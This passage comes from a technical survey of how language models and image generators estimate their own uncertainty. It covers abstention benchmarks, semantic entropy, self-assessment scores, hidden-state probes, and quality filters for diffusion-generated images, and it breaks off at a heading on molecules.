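This evidence comes from one model and a handful of prompts, which the researchers chose because their method gave clear results on them. They had to change the features by much more than the features naturally vary. Activating the unfamiliar-name features for Michael Jordan did not cause a refusal, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They did not estimate how many of the model's hallucinations arise this way.

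*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found internal directions that indicate whether a model recognizes an entity. Manipulating them could make the model refuse questions about entities it knew or invent details about ones it didn't. The directions came from the base model but also affected refusals in the chat version, which suggests that post-training reused an existing mechanism. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a small follow-up, found that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. Changing the recognition features still affected its answers, so the mechanism does not depend on the stored fact being true.

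### Questions that cannot be answered

A question can also be unanswerable even though its subject is familiar. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give when the vet has prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The right dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't stated.

AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets, including questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing details, unclear intentions, subjective answers and answers that may have changed since training. For some mathematics and science problems, the team deleted the background and left only the final question. A language model judged whether each response abstained, which could mean saying "I don't know", pointing out the problem or asking for more information. The judge agreed with human annotators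 on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models are not reliable.

The main measure was recall, the share of questions on which the model abstained out of those where it should have. Most models had nearly perfect recall on one collection of questions with unknown answers, but recall was close to zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on average recall.

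Training models to reason at length before answering made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even on the mathematics and science questions the reasoning models were trained for. When a question left out necessary information, the models often invented it. Their reasoning expressed more uncertainty than their final answers, which suggests that the final answers left out some of the relevant information.

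Tülu 3's developers released a version of the open model after each stage of post-training, and results from these versions fit the argument about incentives. Abstention improved on most kinds of question during the earlier stages, then fell during the last, which used reinforcement learning to reward answers that a program could verify. Kirichenko and colleagues hypothesize that rewarding definite correct answers discourages abstention. A system prompt describing when to abstain improved recall without many more needless refusals, so part of the failure depends on the developer's instructions.

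### Measurements from 2026

AbstentionBench tested older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but newer ones still answer too often. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, adding a scoring rule to each question with a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer. They stated each penalty as an equivalent reward for abstaining, so a penalty of 3 became 75% credit.

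The models abstained more often as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by never answering. Those scores mean that fewer than three-quarters of the answers were right with a penalty of 3, and fewer than nine-tenths with a penalty of 9, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above those levels.

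The team also tried a simple remedy, related to the methods in the next section, in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged the answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer seeking higher accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, the model used the two answers to choose the better one instead of abstaining. The experiment used default settings, so it does not fairly rank the four models.

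Live in the Future, a commentary site, reports results for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. On AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, the model had an accuracy of 57%, the highest at the time, and a "hallucination rate" of 86%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so they cannot both be shares of all the questions. If the hallucination rate is the share of the remaining 43% that the model answered wrongly instead of declining, then it declined about 6% of all questions and got about 37% wrong, which is high but much less alarming than 86%.

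In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of ten smaller open chat models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They tested the models on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, which mixed answerable and unanswerable questions. Before a model wrote anything, they compared its scores for the most likely first token of an answer and the most likely first token of an abstention. In 97.6% of cases, the model then answered or abstained according to which score was higher.

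The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models' internal activity contained information about which questions they should decline. They still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones, with rates ranging from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally represent that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain.

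Nguyen and colleagues found that parts of the network favouring an answer tend to act in earlier layers, while parts favouring abstention act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, refusal was the default and recognition suppressed it. The accounts may differ because they describe different models or different kinds of question, since the Claude finding concerns unfamiliar names and the work by Nguyen and colleagues mostly concerns missing information. A small classifier trained on the parts they identified chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own preference did.

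### Correct responses to unfamiliar questions

When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher whose name it did not recognise, it said it could not name one with confidence. A detector that flagged unfamiliar names would have stopped this honest response and let through the false one about Karpathy.

A model can also get an unfamiliar question right by following a rule. DeepSeek-V3 could not count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", answering 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues consider it possible that dataset shift contributed to V3's errors, but they also assume that the two models had similar training data. If so, the question was about equally unfamiliar to both, and their answers differed because of how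 they worked them out.

Addition is a clearer case. There are $10^{20}$ ordered pairs of whole numbers with up to ten digits, far more than any training set could contain, yet a program that applies the rules of addition gets every sum right. Language models are less dependable, but they can reuse what they have learned. The Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used some of the same features to do ordinary sums and to predict numbers that depended on an addition in very different texts, such as astronomical data.

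## Semantic entropy and other checks on a model's answers

When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the same birthday, it gave three different dates. At least two had to be wrong, which is clear without knowing the right date or whether the question was unfamiliar to the model. Semantic entropy is a score for this kind of disagreement. Other checks involve asking the model whether its answer is true, or estimating correctness from its hidden states.

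### How semantic entropy works

An entropy over sequences of tokens, like the one Malinin and Gales used for translation, treats "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" as different outputs. A model that hesitates between them is only unsure of the wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, therefore proposed measuring entropy over meanings:

1. Sample several answers to the same question from one model.
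2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. A smaller language model trained to recognise entailment makes this decision.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy of the totals.

Entailment has to hold in both directions because "Paris, on the Seine" implies "Paris", but "Paris" does not imply the rest. If $c$ stands for a group of answers to the question $x$, the semantic entropy is

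$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\ln p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} P(y \mid x).$$

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The ordinary entropy is 0.94 nats. Grouping the first two answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

A discrete version needs no token probabilities, which some commercial services do not reveal. It uses the share of sampled answers in each group. If ten answers about the year a bridge opened split into five for 1932, three for 1934 and two for 1930, the semantic entropy is

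$$-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 1.03.$$

The semantic entropy of ten answers is highest, at $\ln 10$ or 2.30, when they all have different meanings. If all ten answers are 1932, the entropy is zero, whether or not the bridge opened that year.

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, an open model with up to 30 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, ten sampled answers contained 3.9 different meanings on average when the model was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83, and counting the meanings gave 0.79.

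### The 2024 evaluation

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested the method more widely in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They aimed to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

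The main experiment used six open chat models from 2023: three sizes of Llama 2, two of Falcon, and Mistral 7B. The questions came from TriviaQA, SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google queries) and SVAMP (school arithmetic problems). For each question, the team sampled ten answers to compute the entropy and one more, at a low temperature, to serve as the model's best answer. GPT-4 judged whether the best answer matched the reference.

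| Score | Average AUROC for wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy over token sequences | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.687 |

The averages cover all 30 combinations of model and dataset. Semantic entropy's AUROC was also stable, between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. The test included all errors, even those a model repeats consistently, so it probably understates how well the method detects confabulations.

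The hidden-state classifier was trained on questions labelled by whether the model had answered them correctly. It performed worse when those questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. Semantic entropy has no such training set, so a change of topic cannot cause this mismatch. However, it can detect the model's errors on a new topic only if they vary from sample to sample.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

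Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, developed the self-assessment method at Anthropic. The prompt gives the model a question and its own proposed answer, followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The score, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to option A. Showing the model several of its other sampled answers improved the score on short-answer tasks.

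P(True) can run without labels, but its probabilities were then poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Giving the model up to 20 worked examples, each marked true or false, improved calibration. Both Kadavath and colleagues and Farquhar and colleagues took these examples from the dataset they were testing on, so their results do not show how well the examples work for another topic. Both teams found that P(True) tended to improve with model size.

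Kadavath and colleagues also trained a model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. This prediction, called P(IK) for "I know", estimates $r(x)$, the probability of success on a prompt. For each training question, the team sampled 30 answers and checked them against a reference. The next table gives the AUROC for a 52-billion-parameter model.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
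|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing stories | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The model's training on trivia carried over well to arithmetic but barely to stories, where almost all its estimates were too low. But P(IK) changed sensibly when the prompt included new information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the team added a Wikipedia article containing the answer.

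### Reading correctness from hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input and predicts whether an answer is correct. Training one requires access to the hidden states and answers labelled right or wrong. Once trained, it adds almost no computation, because it needs only the answer the model has already written.

Some probes still work after a modest change of topic. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, transferred probes between TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. On errors that varied between samples, the probes still had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.92. But both datasets contain short factual questions.

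Larger changes are much harder to handle. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, trained a simple probe on Llama 2 7B's responses in RAGTruth, where annotators marked unsupported claims. The probe's AUROC was 0.80 on RAGTruth as a whole but only 0.64 to 0.69 within each of the three tasks. On SQuAD it was 0.51, about the same as guessing.

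The 0.80 comes partly from pooling, as with the distance scores for summaries. Annotators found unsupported claims in 86% of Llama 2 7B's descriptions of data, compared with 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. A rule that flagged every data description and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 for ReDeEP, a published detector that uses the model's internals. A probe could also identify the data descriptions perfectly from the hidden states, so it could score well without learning anything about truth.

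Commercial models usually hide their internal states, so *Grounding Probes* (2026) gives the finished response to a separate "observer" model and reads the observer's hidden states instead. The score was again higher with all tasks pooled (0.894) than when averaged by task (0.859). The training and test labels followed the same annotation rules, so a high score may partly reflect those rules.

Hidden states may add little once a detector makes good use of the model's output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a strong baseline by combining information from the output. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. Earlier researchers had typically reported results for hidden states alone, often against simpler baselines.

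### Consistent errors

*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) gives an example of an error that semantic entropy misses. Asked "What is a third divided by a half?", a model repeatedly divided 3 by 0.5 and answered 6. The semantic entropy was zero because the answers agreed, but the right answer is two-thirds. According to *Semantic Energy* (2025), nearly half of the unanimous answers in some datasets are wrong.

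Many such errors come from common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose questions tend to elicit these misconceptions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes.

Tan and colleagues examined consistent errors more systematically with versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's wrong main answer. They then measured how well each method separated correct answers from each kind of error. The table gives the range of AUROCs over four models and two question sets.

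| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe, same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probe, other question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

The first row follows almost directly from the definition. If every self-consistent error has zero entropy, its score can at best tie with that of a correct answer. When a share $u$ of the correct answers also has zero entropy, and a tie counts as half, the AUROC is $u/2$, which cannot exceed 0.5. Small differences in sampling or grouping may account for the values slightly above that. The definition did not limit the other methods in this way, but they also did worse on these errors.

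Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than the smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Semantic entropy could therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that consistent errors have different causes and need separate methods. This is a fair defence of their claims, since they say semantic entropy does not guarantee factual accuracy. But a user who sees a low score does not know which kind of error to worry about.

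A second model may help catch self-consistent errors, because models often have different misconceptions. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues combined a probe on the original model with a probe on a second model that read the same answer, which raised detection scores on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. The method still needs labelled answers, and it is unlikely to catch a misconception that both models share.

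Another check is to reword the question. A model could give the same wrong answer every time a single wording is resampled, while a new wording might expose the error. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates questions that a model gets wrong in every wording from those it gets right in at least one. The paper uses "confabulation" for answers that are wrong in every wording, which is nearly the opposite of what Farquhar and colleagues mean by it.

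### Questions with many right answers

Semantic entropy can also be high when all of a model's answers are correct. Kadavath and colleagues mention the request to name a composite number between 1 and 100, which has 74 correct answers. If a model chose among these at random, ten samples would all be different about 53% of the time, giving the maximum entropy of 2.30. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) treats semantic entropy as a measure of data uncertainty, which includes variety that the question allows.

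Strict grouping can cause the same problem on a narrow question. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The year does not entail the full date, so the algorithm put the two answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged the response.

For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues reduced the variety in the answers by asking narrower questions. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, broke these into 150 factual claims, and found that 45 were false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The team added the original claim to each set of answers, calculated the set's semantic entropy, and averaged the results over the six questions.

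This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether they were true. Once the system rejected more than 20% of claims, however, a version of P(True) was slightly more accurate on the remaining claims. The hardest step was writing questions that targeted the claim. The method suits factual claims better than requests for advice or fiction, which have no single answer.

### The cost of sampling

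Computing semantic entropy from ten samples requires generating eleven answers, of which the user sees one. Grouping the answers takes comparatively little compute, because the entailment model is small and only has to compare each new answer with one member of each existing group. Checking a one-paragraph biography requires nearly 130 short answers, because a biography contains about seven claims and the method generates 18 new answers for each.

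Using fewer samples saves computation. Kalai and colleagues' remedy uses the minimum of two, and the model abstains if its answers are inconsistent. But two samples can easily agree by chance. If a model gives the right answer and one wrong answer equally often, two samples agree half the time, while ten all agree only about once in 500 questions.

One can also train a probe to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single run. This requires sampling during training but no correctness labels. *ICR Probe* (2025) compared such probes with an older probe trained on correctness, using three models and four question sets. AUROCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.78 for the semantic entropy probes and from 0.69 to 0.82 for the older one. A probe that predicts semantic entropy well will also predict a low value when the model would consistently give the same wrong answer.

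### Judging correctness automatically

Every AUROC in these comparisons depends on which answers a person or, more often, a program judges to be correct. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Its common F1 form combines the share of the answer's words that match with the share of the reference's words that do.

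If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 and counts as wrong. If the reference is "The capital of France is Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Rome" scores 0.83 and counts as right. Kuhn and colleagues found that their results held under other matching rules, but those rules also compared words.

Length can further distort the comparison. Longer outputs tend to have lower probabilities, so many uncertainty scores rise with length, and the F1 form of ROUGE-L also favours short answers. A score can then appear to detect errors when it mainly detects long answers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) tested this by using length alone as an uncertainty score. Length was competitive with other scores when word overlap or a similar automatic measure determined correctness, but it ranked last when a language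 model judged the answers. The language-model judges also agreed with humans better than the automatic measures did.

Using a language model as the judge reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Farquhar and colleagues checked GPT-4's decisions against human ones before relying on them. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* examined answers that had low semantic entropy but were labelled as hallucinations. In some cases the reference answer was wrong, and in others the judge rejected an answer that matched the reference.

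Even a few such mistakes can make a good detector look worse than it is. Suppose a score ranks all 20 wrong answers above all 80 right ones, but the judge mislabels five of the right answers as wrong. If those five are scattered at random among the other right answers, the measured AUROC falls from 1 to $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5$, or 0.90. A difference of a few hundredths between two methods may therefore be due more to the judge's errors than to the methods themselves.

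### Language models that generate by diffusion

Most language models write from left to right, but some newer ones use diffusion. Diffusion models typically start with a row of masked tokens and fill it in over several steps, often many tokens at once. This can be faster, but it means the model does not compute the usual product of next-token probabilities. Repeated sampling would also use up much of the time saved.

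Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models*, tested four diffusion language models (LLaDA-1.5, Dream, ReFusion and DiffusionGemma) on eight datasets of questions, summaries and translations. They measured the prediction rejection ratio up to the point where half the outputs have been rejected. The table shows results for LLaDA-1.5.

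| Score | TriviaQA | Average over eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| KLE (similarity of meaning between samples) | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Probe trained on correctness | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Confidence when each token is fixed | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Change in meaning between drafts | 0.39 | 0.20 |

Semantic entropy did poorly because it weighted the answers by probabilities that do not suit diffusion. KLE, which also samples several answers but ignores their probabilities, did much better. Semantic entropy improved when the team replaced those probabilities with an estimate designed for diffusion, made by masking parts of the finished text and measuring how well the model restores them. The team trained and tested the probe on the same kind of task, so its result applies only to familiar data.

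The last two scores in the table need no extra samples. One uses the probability of each token at the moment the model fixes it. The other compares the drafts $\tilde{y}_t$ from the model's $T$ steps with the final text $y$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D(\tilde{y}_t, y),$$

where $D$ measures the difference in meaning. An answer that changes until late in the process gets a high score. A wrong answer that appears in the first draft and never changes gets a score of zero, so consistent errors can escape this check too. On multiple-choice questions, LLaDA-1.5 usually finished in one step, so there were no changes to measure and the score was no better than random.

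Multiplying the two scores, with the drafts compared one block of text at a time, worked better than either score alone. The strongest sampling methods were only about 2.3% better on LLaDA-1.5 and needed roughly a hundred times as much additional computing time.

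## Uncertainty scores for generated images and molecules

Most image generators also use diffusion, but they start from random noise instead of masked tokens. During training, the developer mixes a real image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

and trains a network to predict the noise from the mixture. The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ rises, so the image gradually disappears. To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise, removes a little of the noise that the network predicts, and repeats this for dozens or hundreds of steps. Some samplers add fresh noise along the way. With the others, the starting noise $z$ and the network's weights fully determine the picture.

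The starting noise does not indicate whether a generated image will be bad, so filtering out bad images requires a score for each output. However, the usual measures of image quality apply only to large sets of images.

### Measures for sets of images

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A pretrained network turns every image into a list of features, and the evaluator fits a Gaussian to each set. With means $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ and covariances $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ for the real and generated images,

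$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

A lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is better. FID can't be calculated for a single image because it requires the covariance of a set. Even for a set, it combines realism and variety in a single number. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, compared versions of the face generator StyleGAN and found two with nearly the same FID, although one produced good faces and almost every face from the other was distorted.

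*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) proposed measuring precision and recall separately. Precision is the share of generated images that are realistic, and recall is the share of real images that the model could have produced. (For a detector, the same words refer to flags and errors.) Kynkäänniemi and colleagues estimate precision by drawing a sphere around each of 50,000 real images in feature space, just large enough to reach its third nearest real neighbour. A generated image counts as realistic if it falls inside any sphere. To estimate recall, they draw the spheres around generated images and count the real images that fall inside.

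Precision gives each image only a yes or a no, which is too coarse for ranking. It also depends on the training run. In *Towards Uncertainty Quantification in Generative Model Learning*, Morales, Jurie and Fadili (2025) trained 30 diffusion models of the same design on clusters of points, starting from different random weights. The balance between precision and recall varied from run to run, and it varied most for the smallest and largest of the four network sizes they tried.

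### The realism score

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues extended precision to individual images. Let $d(g,r)$ be the distance in feature space between a generated image $g$ and a real image $r$, and let $d_k(r)$ be the radius of the sphere around $r$. The realism score is

$$R(g) = \max_r \frac{d_k(r)}{d(g,r)}.$$

If a real photograph is 10 units from its third nearest neighbour, a generated image 8 units from the photograph scores at least 1.25. A generated image 20 units away scores 0.5, unless another photograph gives it a higher score. An image with a score of 1 or more counts as realistic, because it lies inside the sphere that extends from some photograph to its third nearest neighbour. An isolated photograph has a very large sphere, so the method leaves out sparse regions, where poor images could otherwise score highly.

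The realism score applies OOD detection to the output, since a low score means that the picture is unlike the real ones. However, a good picture of an unusual subject can also score badly. *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis* (2023) describes a related measure, the rarity score, which is the radius of the smallest sphere that contains the generated image. The score is high for images in sparsely populated regions.

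Both scores need a set of real images and a separate network to extract features. *Assessing Sample Quality via the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2024) tries to avoid the separate network by measuring density in the generator's own latent space, where the generator represents images in compressed form. When the researchers ranked 2,000 generated images this way, the top-ranked images had higher precision and realism than the whole set, but less variety.

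### Several pictures from the same noise

Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, propose a score that needs no reference images. To compute it, they change the model slightly and check whether the same starting noise still produces much the same picture.

The changes come from a Laplace approximation. Some weights in a trained network can move a long way without increasing the training loss, so the data have not determined them precisely. Others can hardly move at all. The approximation expresses this as a Gaussian centred on the trained weights $\hat\theta$,

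$$q(\theta) = \mathcal{N}\left(\hat\theta,\; H^{-1}\right),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The Gaussian is wide in directions where the loss is flat and narrow where it is steep. Computing $H$ for a whole image model would be far too expensive, so Jazbec and colleagues use a simplified version for the last layer only. In the ADM image model, this covers about 14,000 of 421 million weights.

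They then score a picture in four steps:

1. Generate the picture from noise $z$ with the original weights.
2. Draw five new sets of last-layer weights from the Gaussian, and generate a picture from the same $z$ with each.
3. Convert the pictures into lists of numbers with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.
4. Measure how much each number varies across the pictures, and combine the variances into an entropy.

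If $v_j$ is the variance of the $j$-th number and $\sigma^2$ a small constant, the score is

$$u(z) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \ln\left[2\pi e\,(v_j+\sigma^2)\right].$$

The user receives only the first picture. Like a deep ensemble, the method measures disagreement between networks, but it needs no further training and works with an existing model.

Comparing CLIP features serves the same purpose as grouping answers by meaning in semantic entropy. Two pictures of a dog on grass can differ at thousands of pixels because the blades of grass are in different places. BayesDiff, an earlier method that also uses a last-layer Laplace approximation, measures uncertainty in pixels. It gave high uncertainty to pictures with cluttered backgrounds, including a good one of a dog, and low uncertainty to some visibly faulty pictures with plain backgrounds. Jazbec and colleagues found the same problem when they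 computed their own score from pixels.

Like semantic entropy, the method misses errors that never vary, such as a six-fingered hand that every set of weights produces.

### How many poor images it finds

For the main test, Jazbec and colleagues generated 12,000 images with each of two models trained on ImageNet and kept the 10,000 that each score rated best. The "random perturbation" method in the table measures how sensitive the intermediate steps are to small random changes. Precision and recall are percentages.

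| Score used for filtering | ADM: FID | ADM: precision | ADM: recall | UViT: FID | UViT: precision | UViT: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 11.31 | 58.9 | 70.7 | 9.46 | 60.9 | 73.8 |
| BayesDiff | 11.20 | 58.8 | 70.6 | 9.16 | 61.8 | 73.7 |
| Random perturbation | 11.39 | 58.8 | 70.7 | 9.20 | 61.8 | 73.5 |
| Generative uncertainty | 10.14 | 61.3 | 69.6 | 7.89 | 64.1 | 71.9 |
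| Realism | 9.76 | 68.0 | 66.3 | 8.24 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Rarity | 10.09 | 65.0 | 67.7 | 8.37 | 67.2 | 67.8 |

The new score clearly did better than the two earlier uncertainty methods, which barely improved on random choice. Likelihood, which favours simple images, did no better than random choice. With ADM, keeping the images with the highest likelihood gave an FID of 11.86.

If the random selection is representative, about 7,300 of the 12,000 UViT pictures counted as realistic and 4,700 did not. A perfect filter would have discarded 2,000 of the unrealistic ones and raised precision to about 73%. Generative uncertainty achieved about a quarter of that improvement. About 1,100 of the 2,000 pictures it discarded were unrealistic, compared with about 780 for random choice.

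Realism achieved roughly three-quarters of the possible improvement, but the test favours it because realism, like precision, measures closeness to real images in a feature space. On FID, the best single score was generative uncertainty for UViT and realism for ADM. Combining the two worked better than either alone, with an FID of 7.60 for UViT. Their rank correlation was only −0.27, so they often flagged different images as poor.

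Filtering also changed the mix of subjects, because each model generated pictures of all 1,000 ImageNet classes and some classes had higher average uncertainty than others. Jazbec and colleagues attribute the loss of recall to this change. Some of the improvement may also come from discarding difficult classes, much as pooling several collections made distance scores look better at judging summaries. For comparisons within a class, the paper shows the most and least uncertain pictures from only two classes, black swans and Tibetan terriers, and reports no human ratings.

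### What the score costs

Generating a picture takes 50 runs of the network, and scoring it takes another 250. The filter discards one picture in six, so each picture it keeps requires an average of 360 runs.

Jazbec and colleagues also found a version that needs much less compute. It makes one extra picture instead of five, in 25 steps instead of 50, so scoring takes 25 runs and each picture kept takes 90 in total. The FID for ADM was 10.36, so this version retained about four-fifths of the improvement over random choice.

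The method's dependence on CLIP is harder to avoid. CLIP was trained on images, so the method does not apply directly to molecules or other kinds of data.

### Judging samples by other standards

Studies from 2026 define quality in quite different ways, so a good result in one need not carry over to another.

Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, count samples as good if a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish them from training data. They object to using only the last layer, because this ignores uncertainty in the earlier ones. Their method, FLARE, uses a random subset of weights from the whole network. It also excludes the noise that the sampler adds, so that only uncertainty about the weights remains. If $\Sigma_t$ is the uncertainty at step $t$, then

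$$\Sigma_{t-1} = a_t^2\,\Sigma_t + b_t^2\,J_t\,\Sigma_\theta\,J_t^{T}.$$

The first term carries over uncertainty from the previous step. The second adds the effect of uncertain weights at this step. Here $\Sigma_\theta$ is the covariance of the weights, and $J_t$ measures how much each weight affects the network's prediction. The numbers $a_t$ and $b_t$ come from the noise schedule.

Gupta and colleagues tested FLARE on artificial time series made of simple waves. They kept the least uncertain half of the sine samples and the least uncertain quarter of the chirp samples, which are waves of changing frequency. The table gives the discriminator's AUROC on these samples. The best result is 0.5, which means the discriminator does no better than chance.

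| Data | BayesDiff | Last layer only | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sines | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Chirps | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Damped sines | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.51 |

FLARE performed best in every comparison, but the data were far simpler than photographs. The last-layer version was FLARE restricted to one layer, without CLIP, so the last-layer results do not directly apply to Jazbec and colleagues' score. The discriminator would also accept exact copies of the training data.

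Lao Beyer and Karaman (2026), in *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance*, use closeness to real images as one of their standards. Flow matching resembles diffusion, but the network learns a velocity that carries noise along a fixed path to an image. Their network, UA-Flow, also predicts how wrong each velocity may be. For a prediction $\bar u$, a true velocity $u$ and a predicted spread $\sigma$, the training loss for each element is essentially

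$$\frac{(\bar u-u)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\sigma.$$

For a given error, this loss is lowest when $\sigma$ equals the size of the error, so the network learns to predict a large spread where it tends to be wrong. Adding up these uncertainties along the path produces a map of which parts of the picture are doubtful.

On 256-by-256-pixel ImageNet pictures, a version that uses CLIP had a rank correlation of 0.44 with distance from real images, compared with 0.42 for Jazbec and colleagues' score. On CIFAR-10 it did worse, with 0.24 against 0.35. Its main advantage is that it requires less computation. Generating and scoring an ImageNet picture took 8.9 trillion operations, compared with 31.4 trillion for the older method and 4.6 trillion for generation alone.

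Both scores also correlated at about 0.4 with rarity, which Lao Beyer and Karaman computed after excluding pictures that fell outside every sphere. The scores therefore tend to penalise unusual pictures, even those that count as realistic. Filtering with UA-Flow worsened FID on CIFAR-10, where it was already low.

Success at a robot task is a standard closer to correctness. In Push-T, a robot has to push a T-shaped block into position, and 62.7% of 1,000 attempts succeeded. Aborting attempts when uncertainty exceeded a strict threshold raised the success rate among the rest to 91.0%, but it excluded 87.8% of attempts, so only about 111 of the 627 successful ones remained. A looser threshold excluded 29.2% of attempts and raised the success rate to 66.8%. Lao Beyer and Karaman describe these results as preliminary.

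### Molecules

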